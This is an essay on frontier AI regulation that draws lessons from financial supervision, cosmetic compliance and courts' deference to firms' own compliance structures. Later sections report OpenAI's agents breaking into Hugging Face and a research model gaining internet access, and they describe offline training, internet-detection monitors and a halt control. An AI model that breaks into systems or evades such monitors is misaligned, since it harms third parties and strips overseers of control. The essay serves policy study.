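Newsom has also signed two laws that would help with the checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The baseline standards are still only a recommendation. Until California adopts them, each developer decides how safe its models have to be.

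## Principles-based financial regulation before 2008

Principles-based regulation sets broad standards of conduct rather than exact limits, and firms and supervisors work out how the standards apply. Its best-known advocate was Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and brokers until 2013. In early 2007, the US Treasury secretary recommended the British approach to American regulators. That September, customers of Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, queued to withdraw their savings.

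### What the FSA meant by principles

One of the FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses required firms to treat customers fairly. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, contrasts this with a fixed rule that a broker must carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. It is easy to tell whether a broker has followed the rule, but a broker could get around it by combining small orders, and some customers would do better if the broker waited. The fairness principle covers both problems, but it doesn't tell the broker what to do.

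The FSA also kept several thousand pages of detailed rules. It gave four reasons for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products, and they went out of date quickly. Senior managers could understand principles more easily, and firms would think about a rule's purpose instead of its exact wording.

Much of the work of regulation moved to the firms, whose senior managers decided what a principle required and set up internal controls to meet it. For large banks, the FSA mainly checked that the controls and reporting lines existed, and did not think it should question a bank's business strategy. It had to approve people for certain senior posts, but it looked more at whether they had criminal convictions than at whether they were competent.

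Principles let the FSA punish conduct that nobody had foreseen. Five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and took £9.96 million in profits for breaching two principles, on due care and risk management. An AI regulator would want a similar power, since nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm.

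### Black's seven paradoxes

Black identifies seven paradoxes, and in most of them principles can both help and hinder the same thing. The rule in the running example already contains a broad standard, "real help". A law could apply that rule to every developer and leave each one to work out what the phrase means.

| Paradox | How it arises | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Officials give broad words an exact meaning in practice, which outsiders may not know | Officials treat a 20% rise in novices' success as "real help", but a new developer cannot find that number in the law |
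| Communication | Plain words help managers see a rule's purpose, but lawyers read them differently, and constant official guidance adds confusion | The chief executive understands "real help" at once, while the lawyers search officials' speeches for hints |
| Compliance | Firms can choose their own methods, but fear of choosing wrongly makes them cautious and alike | Every developer buys the same biology test, even if another would suit its model better |
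| Supervision and enforcement | Firms stop taking principles seriously if nobody enforces them, but demand detailed rules if the regulator punishes every mistake | After fines for honest misjudgements, developers ask for an exact pass mark |
| Internal management | Having to make judgements gives strong compliance teams more influence but overloads weak ones | The safety team has to argue that the help is "real", which is harder than pointing to a failed score |
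| Ethics | A broad standard encourages firms to ask what is right, but its uncertain meaning makes a breach one more risk to manage | The developer compares the likely penalty with the cost of a delay |
| Trust | Principles can build trust between firms and regulators, but need some trust to work at all | The developer shares an unclear result only if it expects officials to treat it fairly |

The ethical paradox looks especially serious for frontier AI because the penalty for breaking SB 53 could be far less than a developer would lose by delaying a model. The internal management paradox was already a problem in finance. In a survey that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

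Detailed rules have most of these problems too. Black points out that a very precise rulebook has more gaps and contradictions, which can leave firms less certain of what to do. She would use principles throughout and add detailed rules in the areas that need them.

### How the FSA supervised Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that got less than a quarter of its funding from savers. It raised most of the rest in financial markets, which stopped lending to it in August 2007. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the news started a run. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

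Northern Rock was supposed to be under "close and continuous" supervision. The FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008 that its supervisors had held only eight of the required meetings between January 2005 and August 2007. After a full assessment in 2006, the FSA gave the bank no programme of improvements and planned to wait three years before the next one. Supervisors did not press the bank's managers on what they would do if markets changed. The supervisory team had too few people, and its own managers did not properly check its work.

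Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, adds that the FSA as a whole believed it was monitoring the bank far more than it was. Parliament's Treasury Committee called the case a "substantial failure of regulation". The auditors, however, thought it impossible to judge whether acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome.

### Banks that measured their own risk

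Banks also helped decide how much capital they needed. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, a bank typically needed £4 million of capital for every £100 million of mortgages, however risky the borrowers were. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let a bank calculate this amount using its own risk models if its regulator approved them.

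The bank estimated what share of borrowers would default within a year and how much of each defaulted loan it would lose. It put these estimates into a formula that regulators had written to calculate the capital needed to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. If a bank expected 1% of its borrowers to default and expected to lose 20% of each defaulted loan, it needed about £2 million of capital for every £100 million of mortgages. If it expected only 0.5% to default, it needed about £1.25 million. A more optimistic estimate therefore freed up money for lending or dividends.

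The FSA approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The bank expected to need less capital, so in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. A run on the bank began less than two months later. The models estimated whether borrowers would repay the bank, but the bank failed because its own lenders stopped lending to it.

Basel II probably did little to cause the crisis, because most banks had barely started using it. But a 1996 amendment to the original Basel accord had let them use their own models for trading risks, and many of those models badly underestimated losses on mortgage securities.

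### Supervision by consent in the United States

In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the largest American investment banks as whole groups. The banks needed a group supervisor to satisfy European law, and no American law gave them one. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley agreed. In return, the SEC let them use their own models to calculate the capital their brokerage businesses needed. The programme was voluntary, so the banks could leave it.

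Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with government help. The SEC's inspector general later found that Bear had met the SEC programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff had noticed warning signs, including Bear's large holdings of mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce those holdings. By late September, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

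On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". He said the programme was flawed from the start because banks could opt in or out. That explanation is incomplete, and it suited the SEC, whose staff had seen the danger and not acted. Bear Stearns also complied with the requirements, so making them compulsory would not have saved it.

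### What failed?

Detailed rules did little better elsewhere than the FSA's broad principles did in Britain, and the FSA kept its eleven principles after the crisis. Both facts weaken the explanation that regulation failed because broad principles gave banks too much freedom, although a specific limit on short-term borrowing might have kept Northern Rock out of trouble.

The FSA had applied a principle much more intrusively in the retail market, where its Treating Customers Fairly initiative required firms to show that they were fair at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. Black notes that the FSA never extended this approach to its oversight of banks' financial soundness. She argues that the problem may have been that the FSA was "not principles based enough".

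That defence is hard to disprove if every failure is blamed on applying the method too little. The retail record was also poor. British banks later paid customers about £38 billion for mis-sold payment protection insurance. They sold some of it while the initiative was running, even though firms had to produce a great deal of evidence.

Another explanation is that supervision was too thin, and the FSA's auditors provide strong evidence for this. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, told Parliament that politicians had pressed the regulator to be less intrusive. The politicians worried about losing business to New York. Retail business faced no such competition, which helps to explain why the FSA supervised it more strictly. After the crisis the FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does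 not work with individuals who have no principles", and the FSA began to interview candidates for important posts. It rejected 25 after 332 interviews.

Everyone may also have relied on the same mistaken ideas. Turner described a belief among bankers, regulators and many economists that markets corrected themselves and that firms were best placed to manage their own risks. Extra supervisors who shared this belief would probably have approved the same models.

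Thin supervision probably explains most of Northern Rock's collapse, but mistaken models and requirements explain more of Bear Stearns's. The form of the rules seems to have mattered less than either.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are much like a bank's risk model. The results determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs, so the developer, like the bank, has a reason to prefer an optimistic estimate. Developers that use similar tests could also all miss the same danger. A regulator that only checked whether developers ran those tests would miss it too, so it needs some tests of its own, preferably based on different methods.

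The comparison is weak in several ways. The FSA supervised tens of thousands of firms, whereas a regulator could watch a handful of AI developers closely. Banks' risk models failed despite decades of data on defaults. Developers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so they probably deserve less trust than the banks did. Governments could limit the damage from a bank failure by lending money or taking over the bank, but they could not recover model weights that thieves had copied and shared.

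The crisis is therefore better evidence about regulators than about how an AI disaster would unfold. AI regulators could easily face similar political pressure, because American politicians worry about falling behind China in AI much as British ministers worried about losing banks to New York.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments first require frontier developers to follow high-level principles, such as that their systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. As safety practices matured, specific rules would replace some of the principles, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities with a set procedure. Some requirements could be specific from the start.

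The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

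Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The sixth assumption is the most doubtful. The FSA's supervisors did not properly challenge Northern Rock's plans, and American meat inspectors struggled to judge safety plans. Judging a company's practices takes nearly as much expertise as writing rules for it. The proposal to build expertise urgently is therefore essential, because broad principles otherwise leave developers largely to supervise themselves.

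Laws passed since then have followed only parts of this plan. SB 53 gives developers the flexibility without the close oversight, and lets each developer set the principle as well as the details. Illinois's auditors and New York's new office will add some of that oversight. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the plan, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and gives a public body, the AI Office, a supervisory role. California's recommended baseline standards would be a step towards specific rules.

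The White House accord is further from it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, similarly argued to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that firms tend to honour voluntary principles only as far as they were already willing to.

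### Steele on financial self-regulation

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, draws a broader lesson from financial crises in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He argues that industry bodies should not be the only ones to answer the central question of who decides when and how companies deploy their AI models.

The history of American stockbroking gives this argument some support. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, power over brokers gradually moved from their self-regulatory organisations to the SEC. Cato considers some of this shift justified because these organisations can fine firms and exclude them from the market. A private AI body with similar powers would need a public supervisor for the same reason.

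Northern Rock's public regulator had ample legal powers, but its supervisors failed to question the bank's plans. A public AI regulator would need staff who could challenge a developer's tests, and political support when they delayed a release.

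## Compliance on paper

In meta-regulation, a regulator induces firms to regulate themselves, on the assumption that their internal rules and checks will change what their staff do. The regulator rarely sees that conduct, and when it cannot judge a firm's work, it ends up judging manuals, training records and signed reports, which are much easier to produce than safer conduct. It can also punish a firm more easily for lacking a document than for ignoring one. For example, anyone can check whether a developer has published the framework that SB 53 requires, but California's attorney general would need records from inside the company to prove that the developer ignored it.

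### Cosmetic compliance, paper systems and honest failure

Compliance is cosmetic when a firm's compliance structures reduce its legal exposure without changing its conduct. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that American law encouraged this by going easier on companies with "effective" compliance programmes. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, such a programme could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60%. Officials can easily see whether a programme has the usual parts, such as a written code, training and a way to report violations, but they struggle to tell whether it is effective, especially after something has gone wrong.

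Suppose a company makes $50 million from an illegal practice and expects a fine of $40 million, which leaves it $10 million ahead. If it spends $5 million on a compliance programme that changes nothing but cuts the fine to $16 million, it comes out $29 million ahead, so the reduction has made breaking the law more profitable.

Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations. But companies need a compliance programme whatever their managers want, because the law treats companies without one harshly. So a regulator can learn little about a company from the fact that it has a programme.

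In the running example, three developers could each report that safeguards A and B had passed their test:

- One developer's lawyers chose a test that the safeguards could not fail, and the company released the model on the date it had always planned. This is cosmetic compliance.
- Another developer's executives took the rule seriously, but the testing team ran short of time and reused the previous model's results. This is a paper system, a set of procedures that exists in documents but does not guide the work. Nobody at the top intended it.
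- The last developer tested carefully, and a user later found a way around the safeguards that nobody had foreseen. This is an honest failure.

All three would publish much the same documents, and a disaster could follow in each case, so an accident alone does not prove that a developer's framework was a sham.

### Mines with the same rules and different results

Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied how paper systems arise without any plan to deceive. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. One, which they call Minerals Inc, had detailed safety standards, regular audits and firm support from its board. Yet when they ranked five of its mines by audit results and injury figures, the worst performed twice as badly as the best.

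Workers at the three low-ranked mines did not trust their managers. Some feared that reporting an incident would get them into trouble, and some thought the procedures existed to protect management. The front-line supervisors, called deputies, came from the crews and spent their shifts with them, so they risked losing friends if they enforced the rules. Superiors had humiliated several deputies for safety decisions that slowed production. Many middle managers saw the system as paperwork and let overdue safety tasks pile up.

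One mine required workers to fill in a hazard analysis card at the start of each shift and before each new job. Miners admitted that they often filled in a week's worth of cards at home in advance, which an auditor who counted the cards would not have noticed.

At the best mines, managers investigated complaints and explained their decisions, even when they decided to do nothing. Crews helped shape the safety programmes. One manager had shut the mine at great expense to deal with a safety problem.

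The mines differed so much partly because the researchers deliberately included leaders and laggards. Poor safety may cause mistrust as well as result from it. Recorded incidents at Minerals Inc fell overall, so the corporate system did some good, but identical standards and audits did not produce similar conduct across the mines.

An AI developer has fewer sites and no comparable history of strikes, so instructions from senior management should be easier to put into practice. But some of its staff are in the deputies' position, because an engineer who tests a model for dangerous capabilities often works alongside the team that wants to release it.

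### Do compliance programmes reduce violations?

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme the sentencing guidelines recommended, and none found that it deterred violations. The most recent, published by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers in 2002, compared companies' programmes with their violations of workplace safety law over time. The programmes made no difference to violations in general, but companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeat violations, the kind that managers are most likely to know about.

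The three researchers suggested that some companies might be using their programmes to hide management's involvement. That is possible, but companies already in trouble also have the most reason to set up a programme, which would produce the same pattern. An older study by M. Cash Mathews covered more than one area of law. It examined 485 corporations and four federal agencies between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations.

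This evidence is old and sparse. The later research on pollution-planning laws and ISO 14001 is more encouraging, but the factories under those laws had to report their emissions publicly, and the certified facilities had annual audits. A company with an ethics code may face neither requirement. Internal systems can change conduct, but probably do so more often when outsiders can see some of the results.

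### Parker's conditions

The legal scholar Christine Parker reached a similar view in *The Open Corporation* (2002). Parker accepted that many compliance programmes were window dressing, but thought regulators should demand better self-regulation instead of giving up on it. An internal system can work only if senior managers are committed to it, the firm has people with the skill to run it and the standing to influence decisions, and regulators and those affected by the firm's decisions can contest them.

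The evidence from the mines suggests that commitment has to reach far below the boardroom. It also complicates the condition about challenge, because middle managers who felt that headquarters was watching them often responded with token compliance or resistance. Parker's kind of openness differs from surveillance in that people can question managers as well as be questioned by them, but a firm could easily introduce surveillance and call it openness.

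Frontier developers have plenty of technical skill, and many of their staff care about safety. They are weakest on scrutiny from outsiders, at least in their written policies.

### What the framework scores can measure

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks in four areas: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance, or who makes decisions and who checks them. For each area, the table gives the median score and the score a company would get if it matched its peers' best commitments.

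| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies could catch up most easily on governance, because other industries have already worked out how to do it.

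These scores assess only documents, so a developer could copy its rivals' best commitments and score three times the current median without running any more tests. If such scores carried legal or commercial rewards, they would encourage cosmetic compliance.

Some developers have already released models that appeared to conflict with their own safety frameworks. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stricter rules, describes several cases. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, and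 conceded that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two outside critics disagreed.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. This looks like a way to limit legal exposure, but it is poor evidence of careless conduct, because Anthropic may do far more than the framework requires.

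Strict promises can also bias the tests they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

### OpenAI before and after the break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Independent researchers who found security flaws said OpenAI initially disregarded them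 too. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The executives' answer is close to what the mine deputies heard when they put safety before production. The account is damaging, although reporters naturally look for warnings that came true. A company of OpenAI's size must receive many warnings, and outsiders do not know how many it acted on.

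In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its framework committed it to pausing development. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. This is good evidence that the framework affected what the company did.

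OpenAI had called the same framework ambiguous in February. The break-in happened between the two decisions. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, but by August the company was under far more scrutiny, and a generous reading of its own rules would have been harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the commitment may not last.

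OpenAI described more changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence about whether a system is safe enough. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

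Some of these changes would be hard to fake. An outsider could time the halt control. The pauses slow OpenAI down in a race, and its new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Safety cases are the most likely to become a formality, because a team with a deadline can write one to justify a decision managers have already made. OpenAI does not claim to have perfected them. In September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". Their value will depend on whether a reviewer can delay a launch, which the two employees who wrote to the executives could not do.

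### Signs of a working system

The most useful evidence is whatever a company cannot produce just by writing another document. For a frontier developer, it would include the following:

- The framework has delayed or changed a release, and outsiders can confirm when.
- Reviewers have rejected some safety cases. If they have approved every one, the review is probably a formality.
- The company can show what it did about a random sample of staff warnings, including those that turned out to be mistaken.
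- Engineers, interviewed alone, can explain the rule and name someone who stopped work over a safety concern without suffering for it.
- The halt control works in a drill that the staff did not expect.

OpenAI's August pause is an example of the first sign, though it delayed development rather than a release. There is little public evidence on the other signs. No single sign is conclusive, since a company could time a pause for a week when it had little to lose. Private interviews are probably the most informative, because those at the mines explained differences between sites that the corporate standards could not.

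Keeping honest records also creates legal risk. Krawiec describes how courts admitted managers' remarks from diversity training as evidence of discrimination, and how lawyers then advised companies to discourage frank discussion and prepare their materials with lawsuits in mind. California would want emails like those from the two employees as evidence in its lawsuit over the break-in. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to put such warnings in writing.

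Harsher enforcement could make this worse. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) found in *Regulation and the role of trust* that when a mining disaster led inspectors in New South Wales to replace advice and persuasion with a much tougher approach, the new approach could be as counterproductive as the old one. A regulator could reduce the problem by imposing its heaviest penalties on companies that ignore or suppress warnings and showing leniency to those that respond promptly and document their response, but it would have to check that the response was real.

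## How firms come to define compliance

A paper system protects a company best when courts and regulators accept it as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process that leads to this, in which regulated organisations' own practices come to define what the law requires. She developed the theory from American laws against discrimination at work. It may also fit frontier AI, where companies wrote safety frameworks first and legislators then required frameworks in much the same format.

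### Edelman's theory, step by step

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race or sex at work, but it did not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Employers responded by creating structures that outsiders could see, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, none of which the law explicitly required.

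Personnel managers and lawyers then presented these structures as the way to comply. Their job was to protect the employer from lawsuits, which is not quite the same as reducing discrimination. They shared their ideas with colleagues at other companies, and the structures became standard.

Courts are the last to be influenced. Judges first merely mention that an employer has a grievance procedure, then treat the procedure as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and eventually accept its existence as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it works. Each such ruling gives lawyers another reason to recommend the same structures.

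This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and some of the structures do work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that hiring goals and timetables for which employers were accountable brought more women and minorities into management, while diversity training did little.

In the running example, suppose a law requires "appropriate" safeguards on any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. One developer tests for this with a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods. Its lawyers call the quiz good practice, consultants sell it to other developers, and soon they all use it. After an attack, a judge asks whether the developer ran the quiz without considering whether a quiz can detect real help.

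### A thousand discrimination cases

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 opinions that federal judges wrote between 1965 and 1999. They searched a legal database for decisions under five anti-discrimination statutes, found about 51,000, and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure.

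A judge counted as deferring if he or she used a structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, and did one of three things:

- never considered whether the structure was adequate;
- called it adequate while describing facts that showed it was not;
- admitted that it was inadequate and relied on it anyway.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a 1984 case in which an appeals court faulted a dismissed hospital worker for not using the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. It also describes a 2000 case in which a New York court considered a harassment policy that told employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but set aside federal guidelines on effective policies because they were not binding,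 and ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. A judge who examined a structure even briefly did not count as deferring, so these figures probably understate how often judges deferred.

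But these figures are percentages of all opinions, so they would have risen somewhat simply because more employers had policies to cite. Precedent could also explain part of the rise, since Supreme Court rulings made anti-harassment policies relevant to some harassment cases. But judges deferred even more often in cases about unequal treatment, where those rulings did not apply. Edelman and colleagues found deference most likely when the person suing lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives.

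Krieger and colleagues estimate that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to without examining it. The odds were only slightly lower still, by about 70%, when the judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot rule this out. But they found the same link when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. So hostility to employees is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

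### Waldman on privacy law

The legal scholar Ari Waldman extended the theory to privacy. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to assess the risks their products pose to people's privacy. For his book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman conducted 125 interviews over four years and sat in on product design meetings, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

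In an interview on a privacy law blog (Solove, in *Ari Waldman Interview*), Waldman describes two companies that had reduced the assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks. One company told its engineers to "just check 'no'" for every risk. Privacy staff talked about risks to the company, such as lawsuits, although the assessments were meant to find risks to users. Outside vendors sold forms that were already more than half complete.

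Regulators can end up relying on a firm's own account of its compliance. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to have outsiders assess its privacy programme. The public version of the first assessment, which is redacted and may omit better evidence, repeated the wording of the order and cited Google's own answers as evidence that the company had met it. An auditor of an AI developer's safety framework could easily do the same.

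Legislators have kept using the approach. Waldman's *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* counts more than fifty proposals for comprehensive American privacy laws in three years. Most of them combine individual rights with internal compliance.

Solove, a privacy scholar who also runs a compliance training business, calls Waldman's book essential reading but thinks many privacy programmes are a good thing. An earlier study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan was also more positive than Waldman's. The chief privacy officers they interviewed often treated the law as a minimum and felt responsible to customers. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose interviewees known as leaders in the field, while Waldman also watched engineers at work. Both accounts could be accurate, because a conscientious privacy officer may have little influence over what engineers build.

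Waldman concludes that no internal programme can provide real accountability and that regulators should judge companies by results. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Interviews and observation can show how a programme becomes a formality but not how often, and the research on hiring goals suggests that internal measures can work if someone outside holds the company to them.

### From company frameworks to statutes

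METR, rather than an AI company, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, before Anthropic published the first one. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul commitments, METR published a list of elements common to the existing frameworks. The list provided a template for anyone writing a new framework or a law about frameworks.

Governments adopted the format in the second half of 2025, first in the EU's Code of Practice and then in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI also used it for a model framework published in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework's "yellow lines" as early warnings and its "red lines" as marking unacceptable risk. METR's December 2025 edition included extracts from SB 53 and the EU Code next to the companies' own texts.

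These rules leave the most important decisions to developers. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set a threshold. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required developers to "describe in detail" how they would evaluate models. The EU Code calls for "appropriate systemic risk tiers", which companies may base partly on "other suitable metrics".

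The Code also requires the tiers to be "measurable". Microsoft's framework uses qualitative thresholds, which the company says it chose for their flexibility. If the EU's AI Office accepted such thresholds, company practice would have helped to define "measurable", but if it insisted on numbers, companies would have to change their practice.

In Edelman's theory, employers built their structures in response to a law, whereas AI developers had frameworks before any law required them. Legislators, not judges, were therefore the first to adopt the companies' approach, and they did so openly. Gallagher attributes this to politics, arguing that no law could have passed without building on what the industry already did.

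| Step | Discrimination law | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A law leaves key terms open | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Documented: SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 |
| Firms set up visible structures | Policies and grievance procedures | Documented, but before the laws: frameworks from 2023 |
| Professionals present them as what the law requires | Personnel managers and lawyers | Partly documented: Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for SB 53 |
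| The structures spread | They became normal among employers | Documented: twelve published frameworks by December 2025 |
| Courts or agencies treat them as evidence of compliance | Over 35% of district court opinions by 1999 | A prediction |

Research on discrimination cases gives some idea of when judges might defer to a developer's framework. Deference is more likely because judges cannot easily observe how carefully a developer tested its model. But California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and a state government has far more clout than a dismissed employee, which makes deference less likely. The danger is therefore greater in private lawsuits, where victims would have fewer resources to challenge the developer's tests.

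California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could be an early test of whether judges defer, in Edelman's sense, to AI developers. OpenAI could cite its Preparedness Framework as evidence that it took care. A judge would be deferring if they accepted this without asking whether the safeguards could have stopped the agents.

Legislators could make this less likely by stating in the statute that having a framework is not evidence that its safeguards were adequate. Official guidance might not be enough, since the New York court in the harassment case set such guidance aside.

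### Learning from practice

This history can also be read more favourably. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the AI companies and a few specialist evaluators had tried to test models for dangerous capabilities, so a legislature that ignored their experience would have been guessing. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has described SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A law that copies the leading companies' practices can also improve safety by obliging the rest to catch up.

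Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but does not think companies should either. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. A legislature can therefore use technical expertise without letting each company set the standards it will be audited against.

One way to tell whether officials have learned from firms or been captured by them is to look for a legal requirement that no leading firm already met. A law that contains only duties the leading firms had already accepted is no evidence that officials formed their own view of what safety requires.

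The state laws partly pass this test. They go beyond company practice by requiring incident reports and, in Illinois, outside audits. In the frameworks METR compared in August 2024, companies said only that they intended to explore outside oversight. But all three states leave each company to decide how safe its models must be.

A legislature could pass the test by adding a useless duty that no company had thought worth accepting. It might be better to require the best commitment any company has made on each point. By SaferAI's scoring, such a law would demand considerably more than any single developer had promised, but at least one developer would have thought each part feasible enough to put in writing.

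Developers might then hesitate to make ambitious promises, because these could become compulsory. But the law would also bind their competitors, whereas Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment bound only Anthropic.

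## Responsive regulation and the missing apex

Even a law that binds every developer needs someone to decide how to respond when one breaks it. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate only when a firm does not cooperate, and relax again when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which also describes enforced self-regulation.

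Responsive regulation starts from the fact that firms obey the law for different reasons. Some managers want to be responsible, others weigh the cost of complying against the likely penalty, and most managers probably do both at different times. An official usually can't tell which kind of manager they are dealing with. Punishing everyone makes willing firms resentful and uses up the agency's budget in court, while calculating firms will take advantage of an official who only persuades. A regulator that begins with persuasion and punishes defiance doesn't need to know a manager's motives in advance.

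### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most regulation should happen. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and suspension of a licence. At the apex the firm loses its licence and goes out of business. A regulator should rarely have to go that far, but managers have more reason to respond to persuasion if they know it can. Ayres and Braithwaite call an agency that holds this power in reserve a "benign big gun", and expect it to settle more cases by talking than a weaker agency could.

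The middle levels also matter, because an agency whose only sanction is to close a business is unlikely to use it over a late report, and firms know that.

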